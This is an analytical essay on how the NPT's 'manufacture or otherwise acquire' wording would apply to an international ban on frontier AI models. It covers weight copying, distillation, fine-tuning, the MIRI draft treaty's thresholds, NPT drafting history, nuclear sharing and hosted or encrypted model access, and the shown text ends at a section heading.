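# What a ban on "otherwise acquiring" frontier AI would cover

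## The treaty clause and the AI models it would be applied to

Under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), nearly every state without nuclear weapons has promised to stay without them. The treaty entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. The central promise is not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" a nuclear weapon, so a state can break that promise without building one.

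Some researchers who want states to agree on limits to artificial intelligence use the NPT as a template. Under such an agreement, states would forgo frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A state that kept a promise not to build one could still get one in other ways, such as having its spies copy one from a foreign company, buying one, or, less obviously, training a weak model on a strong model's answers. If a treaty borrowed the NPT's wording, its parties would be left to argue about what it means to "otherwise acquire" a model, which is physically a computer file.

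### Articles I and II

Article II, in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text that the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs publishes, is a single sentence. In it each non-nuclear-weapon state undertakes four things:

1. not to receive a transfer of nuclear weapons, "or of control over such weapons", from anyone, "directly, or indirectly";
2. not to manufacture them;
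3. not to "otherwise acquire" them;
4. not to "seek or receive any assistance" in manufacturing them.

All four extend to "other nuclear explosive devices", so a state cannot keep a bomb by saying it is for civil engineering, such as digging canals. "Otherwise acquire" is a residual clause, which uses general words to cover what the specific words before it do not. Its scope depends partly on how the negotiators arrived at it.

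Article I puts the matching duty on nuclear-weapon states. They may not transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", or "assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear-weapon state to manufacture or otherwise acquire them.

Articles I and II do not match exactly. Article I bars a nuclear-weapon state from helping others acquire either nuclear weapons or control over them, but Article II mentions control only in the undertaking about transfers. A non-nuclear-weapon state promises not to seek help with manufacture, while a nuclear-weapon state promises not to help with manufacture or any other kind of acquisition. Article I binds only nuclear-weapon states, so it does not stop one non-nuclear-weapon state from helping another. These details matter more for AI than one might expect, because a state can use a model for years without having a copy of it, and a company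 in one country can supply the chips, the model or the expertise to a customer in another.

In Arms Control Today's *Misinterpreting the NPT*, Norman Wulf, who led the US delegation to the treaty's 2000 review conference, described the language of Articles I and II as clear and directive. He found the articles on peaceful use and disarmament full of qualifications. Articles I and II do seem clear for warheads, largely because people agree on what a nuclear weapon is and what it would mean to have one, but neither point is settled for frontier models.

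Two other parts of the NPT have no ready equivalent in AI. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so the definition rests on a date and an event that outsiders could check. An AI agreement that separated holders (states or companies that lawfully have a prohibited model) from forgoing states (those that have promised not to have one) would need a different test, because outsiders can't easily observe that a training run has finished. Article III requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections, called safeguards, on all their fissionable material in peaceful use. Inspectors can therefore look for a weapons programme by tracking a scarce physical substance. A model contains no such substance, although making one does depend on scarce chips.

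### How a frontier model comes to exist

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. The weights start out arbitrary. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model, and an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the outputs. A frontier model has hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

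The usual measure of a training run is its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues place near the state of the art as of August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP (a three followed by 24 zeros). Nvidia's H100, a specialised AI chip that policy proposals use as a yardstick, performs about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. A single H100 working at half that speed would need roughly 190 years to do the arithmetic for DeepSeek-V3. Developers instead link thousands of chips in a data centre and finish in weeks or months.

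Training produces a file containing the model's weights. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run, copy and alter the model. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), anyone who wanted AI to carry out forbidden research in secret would, under most plausible regimes, need unmonitored chips as well as the weights of a capable model. But running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it.

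A developer can let others use a model in two ways. With hosted access, the weights stay on the supplier's machines, and customers send requests over a network and get answers. The supplier can monitor what customers do and cut off their access. With an open release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model an open-weight model. The developer then has no practical way to recall the copies.

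Other people can also build on an existing model. Fine-tuning is further training of a model, usually on much less data than the original run, to give it a new skill or change how it behaves. It requires the model's weights, or a supplier willing to do the training for a customer. Distillation requires only a strong model's outputs, which a developer collects and trains another model to imitate. Distillation already creates a problem for rules based on training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on a developer who trains a large "teacher" model above a legal threshold, never deploys it, and distils it into a marketable model below the threshold.

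### Copying, and the five routes

The most important difference between a model and a warhead is that someone can copy a model's weights without depriving the holder of them. When a warhead changes hands, the previous owner can discover the loss by counting the stock. After someone copies a weights file, the owner still has a working file, so an inventory would not reveal the copying. The copy can easily be copied again, so one lapse can create any number of new holders. Returning the file achieves nothing unless everyone can be sure that no duplicate remains, which is very hard to prove.

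This is why proposals for AI agreements concentrate on hardware. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute acknowledges in the *Summary* of its draft treaty that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, so it would control AI mainly through the chips used for training. Nvidia designs most of those chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them with machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Unlike software, chips can't be duplicated by copying a file. The approach is sensible for controlling training, but it leaves a gap in enforcing a ban on "otherwise acquiring" AI, because a state that obtains a finished model doesn't need the training run that inspectors were looking for.

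A forgoing state might end up with a frontier model, or something close to one, by five main routes. In theft, an intruder or insider copies the weights from a holder's machines. In a purchase, the state pays for a copy, a licence, or the company that owns the model. In foreign-hosted training, it trains the model on chips, usually rented, in another state. In distillation, it puts questions to a stronger model, often as a paying customer, and trains its own model on the answers. In fine-tuning, it downloads an open-weight model and trains that model further until the result is one the state would not have been allowed to build under the treaty.

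Stealing or buying a model that somebody else made looks like acquisition in the everyday sense. In foreign-hosted training, distillation and fine-tuning, the acquiring state does some of the training itself, so a ban on "manufacture" arguably covers them already. Whether it does depends on how much of the making has to happen at home and how much new training a modified model needs to count as a new one.

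### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed text to test these routes against is the example treaty by Scher and colleagues, mentioned earlier, which the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI is a research organisation that considers catastrophe the most likely result of building superhuman AI with present methods, so its draft treaty is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence. The draft defines this operationally as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity.

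The draft is a proposal that no state has adopted, and no treaty in which states forgo frontier models exists. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for such an agreement was missing, and they kept that sentence when the paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026 (Scher et al., 2026). The closest existing arrangement between governments is the "super intelligence" dialogue that the US and China agreed to in September 2026, which Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported would meet by November. It is a channel for exchanging views and notifying each other of incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that it has no means of enforcement or verification and is not arms control. President Trump has declared that the United States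 opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

A bill in the US Congress would ban acquiring superintelligent systems, as well as developing, deploying or distributing them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. It is still in committee, and as domestic law it would apply only in the US.

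The MIRI draft relies on four numerical limits:

| Activity | Limit | Rule above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training run, chiefly on models older than the agreement | 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Any training run | 10^22 FLOP | The state must report it in advance, and US and Chinese inspectors on site must approve it |
| Cluster of AI chips | Capacity of 16 H100s | The state must declare it, house it in a monitored facility and admit inspectors |

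The draft counts fine-tuning as "post-training", along with any further training of a model that predates the agreement. A new treaty body, the Coalition Technical Body, could authorise exceptions for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. It could also change the thresholds, subject to a veto by the United States or China.

The draft's training ban applies to every party, including the United States and China, whereas the NPT allows some states to have nuclear weapons and forbids others from having them. The United States and China would, however, start as the only members of the council that runs the agreement. The draft also creates an inequality by letting people continue to use existing models. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 such models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. Companies that trained large models before the agreement would therefore keep them,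 and states without one would have a reason to want a copy.

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose to limit training compute because developers can estimate it in advance. They set the ban at 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the leading models of August 2025, to leave a margin for better algorithms. That margin would not last on its own, because they cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, after two years a run of 10^24 FLOP would match one that took 9 × 10^24 at the start. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training.

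The limit for post-training is lower because many of the older models are already openly available on the internet. Scher and colleagues do not think anyone can stop people from running these models, but they think states can prevent large modifications to them.

The chip limit is meant to make the training limits hard to break in secret. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and almost no private person would own that many. At 8-bit precision and half their rated speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. An undeclared cluster of this size, which is still legal, would reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks, and the limit for training a new model, 10^24 FLOP, in two years. The chip limit is therefore a much weaker guard against illegal fine-tuning than against illegal training from scratch.

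All these figures are guesses, as Scher and colleagues say. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compared eight proposals and found that only four name any compute threshold. Of those four, the MIRI draft has the lowest ceiling on total training compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training above 10^25 FLOP, while Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals would ban it above 10^27, a thousand times the MIRI figure. A model prohibited under one of these treaties could therefore be legal under another. Only the MIRI draft sets a separate numerical threshold for banning post-training.

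Each of the four limits applies either to training or to a stock of chips. A state that copied a finished model onto a drive would exceed none of them, even if the model had taken 10^26 FLOP to train. The draft's opening article forbids developing or deploying superintelligence "by any means", but receiving a copy of a frontier model that falls short of superintelligence is not obviously a way of developing superintelligence.

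## What "otherwise acquire" means in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Ireland used the words "otherwise" and "acquire" together in a 1960 UN resolution, eight years before states signed the treaty. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Shaker, 1980) traces the wording from that resolution to the final text. Mohamed Shaker is well informed but not neutral, because he belonged to the Egyptian delegation during the negotiations, and the United States and the Soviet Union rejected several amendments proposed by Egypt, then called the United Arab Republic (UAR).

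### From the Irish resolutions to Article II

Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, first asked the UN General Assembly to act on the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958. According to Sokolski's *What Does the History of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Tell Us*, his main concern was the nuclear weapons that the United States was sending, or proposing to send, to West Germany and NATO. He was worried about a friendly government handing over a finished bomb, whereas today the subject brings to mind governments that secretly collect equipment and know-how. He also thought that a promise not to build nuclear weapons depended on a promise not to supply them, because a state that expected a nuclear power to arm its rival would try to build its own.

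The promise that Ireland wanted from states without nuclear weapons grew over four years, and the Soviet Union later proposed a longer one:

| Text | What states without nuclear weapons would promise |
|---|---|
| Irish amendments, 1958 | Not to start manufacture during talks on suspending nuclear tests, or during a suspension |
| Irish resolution, 1959 | Not to manufacture the weapons (as one idea for an agreement) |
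| Irish resolution, 1960 | To refrain from manufacture "and from otherwise attempting to acquire them" |
| Irish resolution, 1961 | "not to manufacture or otherwise acquire control of such weapons" |
| Soviet draft treaty, 1965 | Not to manufacture them or prepare to, alone or with other states, at home or abroad |
| NPT, 1968 | Not to receive them, manufacture them, otherwise acquire them, or seek or receive help in manufacturing them |

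The General Assembly unanimously adopted the 1961 text, which diplomats came to call the Irish Resolution. Shaker cites E. L. M. Burns, Canada's disarmament negotiator, who explained that the word "control" allowed the United States to vote in favour while still sharing the use of some weapons with its allies. A Swedish text of the same year, which Sokolski quotes, spoke of "manufacturing or otherwise acquiring such weapons" and did not mention control. On this point, Article II is closer to the Swedish wording than to the Irish.

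None of the Irish texts called for a separate promise from these states not to receive a weapon. In 1961, "otherwise acquire" therefore had to cover a gift from an ally, the case Aiken cared most about. The NPT has a separate ban on receiving transfers, so there the phrase mainly adds the unusual case in which a state ends up with a weapon that it did not build and that nobody handed to it.

The negotiators intended the words to be broad. The General Assembly's first principle for the treaty, set in 1965, was that it should have no loopholes through which weapons could spread "directly or indirectly" or in any form. In August 1967 the two superpowers presented identical drafts to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, and Poland's delegate remarked that "any", "whatsoever" and "otherwise" allowed no exception. Poland was defending a text co-written by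 its ally, the Soviet Union, so his remark is weak evidence of what everyone else understood. But delegates in Geneva later spent much of their time arguing over whether the text was broad enough, and the superpowers kept answering that it was.

### Transfers from anyone, in any form

Earlier drafts had specified who could not receive the weapons. The American draft of 1965 covered transfers into the national control of a non-nuclear state, and the Soviet draft covered transfers to states or groups of states. Malta pointed out in 1966 that both left out individuals and organisations other than states. The final text bars a nuclear-weapon state from transferring weapons to "any recipient whatsoever", and a non-nuclear-weapon state from receiving them from "any transferor whatsoever". Shaker takes these phrases to include private persons, companies, alliances and a United Nations peacekeeping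 force. They also bar one nuclear-weapon state from transferring a weapon to another, which neither of the 1965 drafts did.

The ban on indirect transfer covers transfers through middlemen. In a November 1967 memorandum to the two superpowers, Switzerland said it understood "indirect" in the draft to refer to the supply of arms, explosives or military technical help through a third party, whether or not that party had joined the treaty. Gerard Smith, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave the Senate a similar explanation in 1969. He said American laws often used such wording to prevent evasion, and gave the example of a transfer through an intermediary outside the treaty.

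The UAR still wanted to add the words "in any form whatsoever". Its delegate explained that a transfer might be a gift or a sale, might convey full ownership or only some of an owner's rights, and might be permanent or temporary. The Soviet and American delegates replied that the articles already ruled out the spread of weapons in any form. The UAR did not get its amendment, but this reply makes it hard to argue later that a purchase or a loan is not a transfer.

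The treaty is less clear about carelessness. In March 1966 the UAR warned that a transfer might result from omission, negligence or even an accident, and that neither superpower's draft covered this. Articles I and II as adopted do not mention negligence. Eric Stein, an international lawyer whose definition of "control" Shaker adopts, reads the word to mean that a nuclear-weapon state may not give others so much access to its weapons that they could take them away. That would make some kinds of carelessness a breach by the owner. A state that took an unguarded warhead would surely have acquired it, even though there would be no obvious transferor.

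### Building abroad, or with someone else

In 1954, as part of the arrangements for joining NATO, West Germany promised not to manufacture atomic weapons on its territory. It could have built a bomb in another country, joined a project there, or accepted a finished weapon from an ally without breaking the terms of that promise.

Soviet bloc states proposed wording that covered manufacture abroad. In 1960 Poland put forward a draft resolution asking states not to manufacture nuclear weapons "on their own or other territory". Bulgaria was ready to vote for Ireland's draft that year, but told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that Poland's had the advantage of covering manufacture abroad. The committee never voted on the Polish draft. The Soviet draft treaty of September 1965 included the idea in full, with states without nuclear weapons promising not to manufacture them, or prepare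 to, either independently or with others, "in their own territory or in the territory of other States".

Shaker thinks the drafters had the West German pledge in mind, and the politics of the time make that likely. Selezneva's *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* describes how the Soviet Union and its allies found any West German access to nuclear weapons unacceptable so soon after the Second World War. The Soviet draft was meant to close off every way West Germany could get around its pledge.

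The NPT has none of this wording. Article II bans manufacture without mentioning places, partners or preparations. The shorter text probably covers at least as many places, because it has no phrase such as "in its territory" to limit it. A state that built a bomb in a borrowed laboratory abroad would still have manufactured it.

Joint work is harder to classify. Suppose a non-nuclear-weapon state sends engineers to help a nuclear-weapon state build warheads, and the warheads stay there. Under the Soviet draft, this would apparently have counted as manufacture together with another state. Under the NPT, somebody has to decide whether the first state was manufacturing or only assisting, and, as Shaker points out, the treaty does not forbid non-nuclear-weapon states to assist nuclear-weapon states. The engineers would also go home knowing more about warheads, which might count as their state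 receiving assistance. The Soviet wording would have avoided that argument, but it would have made the clause longer and probably the negotiation too.

### The amendment on private companies

In September 1967 the United Arab Republic proposed an extra paragraph for Article I. It would have required each nuclear-weapon state to take appropriate measures to ensure that "no person, company, enterprise or private, public or semi-public body" under its jurisdiction and engaged in nuclear activities took part in anything the article prohibited. Nigeria proposed a similar duty for every party to the treaty.

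The UAR's delegate argued that governments and their official agencies might respect the treaty in good faith while private firms did not. He said that firms independent of the state already played a large part in the arms business, and he did not want so important a treaty to depend on differences between national legal systems. He added that other treaties often contained such clauses. Canada replied that Article I already covered the point by implication.

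Both superpowers rejected the amendment, for different reasons. The Soviet delegate considered Articles I and II broad enough already, since they covered every possible recipient of nuclear weapons, including private individuals and associations. The American delegate relied mainly on US law, which required the government to remain in control of work on nuclear weapons, so in his view the treaty needed to cover only what governments undertook.

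Neither answer fully addresses the UAR's proposal. The UAR asked about companies as suppliers, but the Soviet reply dealt with companies as recipients. The American reply was a fair description of how the United States made warheads in 1968, but a state that wants a bomb also needs pumps, special steels, machine tools and advice, all of which private firms sell. The UAR did not press the matter after the replies.

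Lawyers have differed over whether the omission matters. Georges Fischer, a French specialist whom Shaker cites, thought the negotiators should have kept both the Egyptian and the Nigerian proposals because the private sector's role in the nuclear field was growing. Shaker holds that general international law already makes a state responsible for treaty violations by persons under its jurisdiction. That seems to overstate the law. A state is usually responsible for a private company's act only if it directed the company, adopted the act as its own, or failed in a duty to prevent it. The amendment would have created such a duty.

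The UAR also tried to close a gap in Article II, which did not forbid one non-nuclear-weapon state from helping another that stayed outside the treaty. Canada thought the loophole was theoretical. The UAR's delegate answered that what is theoretical at one time and place may become practical at another. The superpowers again refused to change the text. They said such help would count as a violation anyway, since everyone would presume that the helper wanted a bomb for itself. They added that Article III already required safeguards on exports of nuclear material. The American lawyer Mason Willrich objected that those safeguards apply to exports for peaceful purposes, so they do not clearly cover uranium sent openly for a weapons programme. Shaker concluded that the loophole was real and that the parties should amend the treaty.

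### William Foster's test of purpose

The negotiators never settled when "manufacture" begins. Sweden's delegate, Alva Myrdal, compared the process to a long ladder with many rungs. The negotiators did leave two documents that suggest how to judge a doubtful case.

In a memorandum of November 1967, Switzerland interpreted the whole phrase "to manufacture or otherwise acquire" as not covering several activities, provided that a state carried them out for civil purposes. It listed uranium mining, enrichment (concentrating the type of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction), the extraction of plutonium from used fuel, and the production of fuel elements or heavy water. Most of these are also steps toward making a bomb, so under this reading, whether an activity is allowed depends almost entirely on its purpose.

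The other is a statement by William Foster, Smith's predecessor at the American arms control agency, which he added to the record of the Senate's hearings on the treaty in 1968. The United States did not think it possible at that time to define manufacture comprehensively, so Foster offered a test. Facts indicating that an activity was meant to obtain a nuclear explosive device "would tend to show non-compliance". The test would cover building an experimental prototype and producing components relevant only to such a device. Enriching uranium or stockpiling fissionable material for a peaceful programme would not in itself be a breach if done under safeguards. Foster thought inspection would help to calm suspicions, but he did not think it could settle the question alone.

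Foster's test is attractive because nobody has to list every machine that might contribute to a bomb. A centrifuge can make reactor fuel or bomb fuel, and the test depends on what its owner wanted it for. But purposes are hard to prove. An accused government will normally have a peaceful explanation ready, so the case has to rest on other evidence, such as secrecy, military involvement, or equipment with no believable civil use. The statement's legal standing is also limited, because it records how one co-author explained the treaty to its own legislature, and other parties need not accept it. It is still valuable evidence because it comes from someone close to the drafting. Like the Swiss memorandum, it treats the same activity as lawful or unlawful depending on its aim.

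### Libya's purchases

Libya joined the NPT in 1975. According to the Arms Control Association, from the 1980s on it failed to report various nuclear activities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the treaty's inspections. Much of its equipment came from the black-market network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In December 2003 Libya announced it would give up its weapons programmes, and inspectors could then see what it had bought.

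According to an IAEA report, Libya received a uranium conversion plant, several types of gas centrifuge with supporting equipment, tools for making centrifuge parts, and some uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. In late 2001 or early 2002 it also received documents on the design and fabrication of a nuclear weapon. Libya told the inspectors that it had never checked whether the documents were credible or tried to use them. The report describes the foreign network as decisively important to Libya's "clandestine nuclear weapon programme".

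Nothing on the list is a nuclear weapon, so on a strict reading of Article II, Libya had neither received nor "otherwise acquired" one. The ban on seeking or receiving assistance in manufacture fits much better. Foster's test would also support a finding of manufacture if the facts showed that the equipment was for a bomb. The documents are especially hard for Libya to defend, because a weapon design has no civil use. Article II forbids a state to seek or receive assistance whether or not the assistance works, which answers any argument that papers Libya never tried to use assisted nothing.

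The IAEA's board reached a narrower conclusion. In a resolution of 10 March 2004, it found that Libya's past failures under its safeguards agreement "constituted non-compliance" (IAEA, 2004). It reported the matter to the UN Security Council for information only and commended Libya for putting things right. A later IAEA report described Libya's failure to report nuclear material and facilities as a failure to meet its obligations under the safeguards agreement. It separately recorded the receipt of the weapon documents as a fact. This distinction makes sense because the board judges whether states keep the safeguards agreements that Article III of the NPT requires, while the treaty appoints no body to judge breaches of Article II.

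Individual governments can judge for themselves whether a state has violated the treaty. In August 2005 the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance With Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* accused Iran of violating both Articles II and III, while treating Libya's renunciation as a remarkable success. The department explained that it had begun to identify violations article by article because a state might break Article III by simple error, whereas a violation of Article II was necessarily wilful. It described an Article II violation as "an effort to manufacture or otherwise acquire" a weapon, or seeking or receiving help with manufacture.

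The word "effort" does not appear in Article II. It is closer to the Irish text of 1960, in which states would have refrained from "attempting to acquire" weapons, but that phrase was dropped the following year. A lawyer defending an accused state could argue that the treaty bans only acquiring, so a state that tries to buy a warhead and fails has not broken that part of it. The ban on seeking assistance covers only help with manufacture. The American reading is more sensible as policy, since a ban that applied only after a state had its bomb would come too late, but the text does not fully support it.

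Khan, who supplied Libya, worked in Pakistan, which has never joined the NPT. Article I would not have bound Pakistan even as a member, because the treaty does not count it as a nuclear-weapon state. The Egyptian amendment would not have covered Khan's firms and middlemen outside the nuclear-weapon states. Nigeria's version, which placed the duty on every party, would have come closer to covering them.

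### Warheads left behind in 1991

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, thousands of its nuclear warheads were in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. The three new states had not manufactured the warheads, and no one had transferred the warheads to them, so if they had acquired nuclear weapons at all, they had "otherwise acquired" them.

This kind of event had come up during the negotiations. In March 1966 the UAR's ambassador, Hussein Khallaf, attacked an American draft that would have allowed an association of states to hold nuclear weapons. He asked what would happen to the arsenal if the association later dissolved, and whether its members would divide it up. The superpowers removed the option of an association, so his question no longer needed an answer. The United States also told its allies, in answers it made public in 1968, that the treaty would not stop a future federal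 European state from succeeding to the nuclear status of a member such as Britain or France, provided the new state controlled its own defence and foreign policy. Shaker agrees, reasoning that such a succession involves no transfer.

Neither precedent settles the case of 1991. A European federation would have absorbed a nuclear-weapon state, whereas Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had broken away from one. One could argue that they acquired weapons, because each was a new state with warheads on its soil and "otherwise" allows no exceptions. One could also argue that they did not, because acquiring something normally means doing something to get it, and these states had only become independent. Moscow also kept the codes needed to fire the long-range missiles, so it is doubtful how far the three states really had the weapons. They had not yet joined the NPT as non-nuclear-weapon states either,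 so Article II did not yet bind them as such.

Governments settled the matter by negotiation. In the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992, the three states promised to join the NPT as non-nuclear-weapon states, and all had done so by the end of 1994. Article IX's definition of a nuclear-weapon state, with its 1967 cut-off, made it hard for them to claim any other status. SIPRI's *Nuclear arms control and non-proliferation* lists Russia among the five states that meet this definition, although the qualifying nuclear tests were Soviet. Of the four states that inherited Soviet nuclear weapons, only Russia also inherited the Soviet Union's legal status and its seat on the Security Council.

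Ukraine gave this up less readily than the others. Its parliament claimed ownership of the warheads in 1993, and many were still there when Ukraine joined the NPT in December 1994. The last left for Russia in 1996, so for about a year and a half Ukraine was a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear weapons on its territory. This was tolerable because the weapons were leaving on an agreed schedule, and no court or treaty body had to decide how Article II applied to them. The article does not expressly prohibit having a weapon, so a state that already had one when it joined, and did nothing to get another, would not obviously have broken its promise.

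An AI agreement that used these words would leave the same doubt about any state that already had a copy of a prohibited model when it joined.

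## Having a model, controlling it and having access to it

Some later treaties, unlike Article II, expressly ban having a nuclear weapon. The members of the South Pacific nuclear-free zone agreed not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire, possess, or have control over" a nuclear explosive device, according to the reference page *The Antarctic Treaty*, which also covers other nuclear-free zones. They separately agreed to prevent the stationing of such devices on their territory. The extra words matter mainly when one state's weapon is kept in another state. AI models would far more often be held by one party and controlled by another. A ministry can use a model every day without having a copy, and a data centre can store a copy that the centre's owner cannot read.

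### Four positions a state could be in

With an unrestricted copy, a state has the weights in readable form and enough chips to run them.

With a locked copy, the model's weights are on a machine in the state's own building, but the supplier has encrypted them. The machine decrypts them only inside protected hardware, after checking for tampering. Nvidia sells a version of this feature as "confidential computing". The state can query the model but can't read the weights.

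With hosted access, the state has no copy of the file at all, only an account with the supplier.

A state might also have only the chips, data and engineers to train a comparable model, without having trained one.

| Position | Can the state run the model if the supplier objects? | Can it copy the model? | Can it alter the model? | Who can cut it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted copy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nobody, short of taking its chips |
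| Locked copy | Until the key expires, if it ever does | Only in encrypted form | Only as far as the supplier's software allows | The supplier, if the key needs renewing |
| Hosted access | No | No | Only through services the supplier offers | The supplier or its government |
| Ability to produce an equivalent | Yes, once it has trained one | Yes, once it has trained one | Yes, once it has trained one | Whoever supplies its chips, until training ends |

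Having an unrestricted copy of a frontier model counts as acquiring it on any sensible reading, but being able to produce an equivalent does not. Japan has the plutonium and the industry to build a nuclear weapon and still complies with the NPT, and every state with a large data centre would have a similar ability in AI. A treaty can limit that ability directly, as the MIRI draft does with its rules on chips, without treating a state with many chips as if it already had a model.

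Locked copies and hosted access are harder to classify. Governments have argued since the 1960s about a nuclear arrangement that resembles the locked copy.

### American bombs on allied soil

In 1957 the United States began supplying non-nuclear NATO allies with missiles that could carry nuclear warheads, as PIR Center's *Russia US Nuclear Nonproliferation Dialogue* (2025) recounts. Agreements with the Netherlands, Italy, West Germany and others kept the warheads in American custody. The practice continues with aircraft. *The Legality of Nuclear-Weapons Sharing Arrangements Under International Law* (Colangelo, 2025) cites an estimate that about 100 American bombs were held at six air bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey in 2024. Allied aircraft could carry these bombs in a war, and allied crews train to do so.

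Writers often call the arrangement a dual key. The lawyer Mika Hayashi, whom Colangelo quotes, says the keys are figurative. The United States always keeps the first, and the second lets the host refuse a launch from its territory. The host can therefore block the use of a bomb but can't use one alone. NATO puts it more strongly in a policy statement updated in May 2026, saying that the United States "maintains absolute control and custody" of the weapons.

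The American legal reading of the NPT dates from answers that the United States gave its allies in April 1967. *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear…* (Alberque, 2017) reprints them. Under this reading, the treaty allows whatever it does not forbid, so allies may own the aircraft and missiles, take part in planning, and host American warheads. Hosting the warheads involves no transfer "unless and until a decision were made to go to war", and the American view is that the treaty would no longer apply from then on.

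The drafting history partly supports this reading. Soviet negotiators had wanted to prohibit "access" to nuclear weapons, "participation in" nuclear arrangements and "emplacement" on allied territory, but according to Alberque they dropped all of this wording in September 1966. Earlier that year, President Lyndon Johnson had offered the Soviet premier a narrower definition of proliferation. He wrote that it occurred when a country without nuclear weapons gained its own arsenal, or gained "the right or ability to fire nuclear weapons" without an existing nuclear power's specific agreement at the time.

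Colangelo thinks nuclear sharing is lawful but admits that the American case has weak points. A host country's veto over a launch looks like some degree of control. Defenders reply that the veto only reflects the host's sovereignty over its territory. Colangelo finds this reply weak because states can sign away parts of their sovereignty by treaty. He also asks who would fly the aircraft, since an allied pilot who released the bomb would seem to have had ultimate control of it.

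Hood (2025), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*, finds the words "transfer" and "control" ambiguous. To "transfer" a weapon can mean to move it from one place to another, which would include stationing it on an ally's territory. It can also mean to hand over possession or control of the weapon, which stationing arguably doesn't do. "Control" can mean a restraining or directing influence, which an ally that helps set nuclear policy may have. It can also mean power over the weapon, and it isn't clear whether a share of that power is enough.

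The United States also argues that the Soviet Union knew of this reading and kept quiet. Hood doubts that this bound even the Soviet Union. Nicholas Katzenbach, a senior State Department official, wrote in 1968 that the Soviet Union "could not be expected to be bound by unilateral interpretations". The United States did not publish its reading until eight days after the treaty opened for signature, when 56 states had already signed. A Swedish diplomat later confirmed that Sweden had signed without knowing of it. Hood's argument is stronger, because two governments can't privately decide what a treaty means for all the others.

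The dispute continues. Russia told the treaty's 2015 review conference that NATO's arrangements were a blatant violation. In 2023 it began stationing its own warheads in Belarus, and President Putin defended this by saying the Americans had done the same for decades. The Non-Aligned Movement (2026), which speaks for many developing countries, again called weapon-sharing "a clear violation" in a statement to the 2026 review conference. The conference closed on 22 May without an agreed declaration (Global Issues, *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus*, 2026).

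### A sealed server in the national data centre

Suppose an American company installs a frontier model with encrypted weights in a forgoing state's national data centre. Civil servants use the model all day, but the company keeps the decryption keys.

On the American reading of the NPT, this would probably not be a transfer, because control of the weights did not cross the border with the machine. Sri Lanka argued at the 1985 review conference that moving a weapon to a non-nuclear state was itself a transfer. On that reading, the company and the state would both be in breach. Drafters who wanted to stop such servers would do better to follow the South Pacific nuclear-free zone treaty and prohibit stationing explicitly.

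Johnson's definition is more useful here because its test is whether the state can run the model without the supplier's agreement. If the server needs a new key from the supplier every week, the state can use the model for at most seven days after the supplier objects. If the key is permanent, the state can use the model for as long as the hardware lasts, so it has acquired the model in Johnson's sense, even though it can't copy or alter it.

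Even with a weekly key, the supplier's consent is much looser than an American president's. A president would decide on a particular use of a particular bomb, whereas a supplier that renews a key approves a week of requests in advance, perhaps millions, without knowing what they will be. The supplier could have the server send back a record of the requests, but a foreign government would probably refuse to let a company read its confidential work.

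The comparison with NATO also fails on custody. American personnel look after the bombs in Europe, but a sealed server might have nobody from the supplier nearby, so only the lock would protect it. The host could spend months attacking the hardware in a laboratory, and if it succeeded it would have an unrestricted copy, possibly without the supplier ever finding out. An agreement that allowed locked copies would at least need in-person inspections to check that the machines were still there and intact.

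The host can also use the server for productive work from the first day, whereas a stationed bomb may help to deter an attack but nobody uses it in peacetime. A state with a locked copy therefore already has much of what it would want from an unrestricted one.

### Handing over the keys in a crisis

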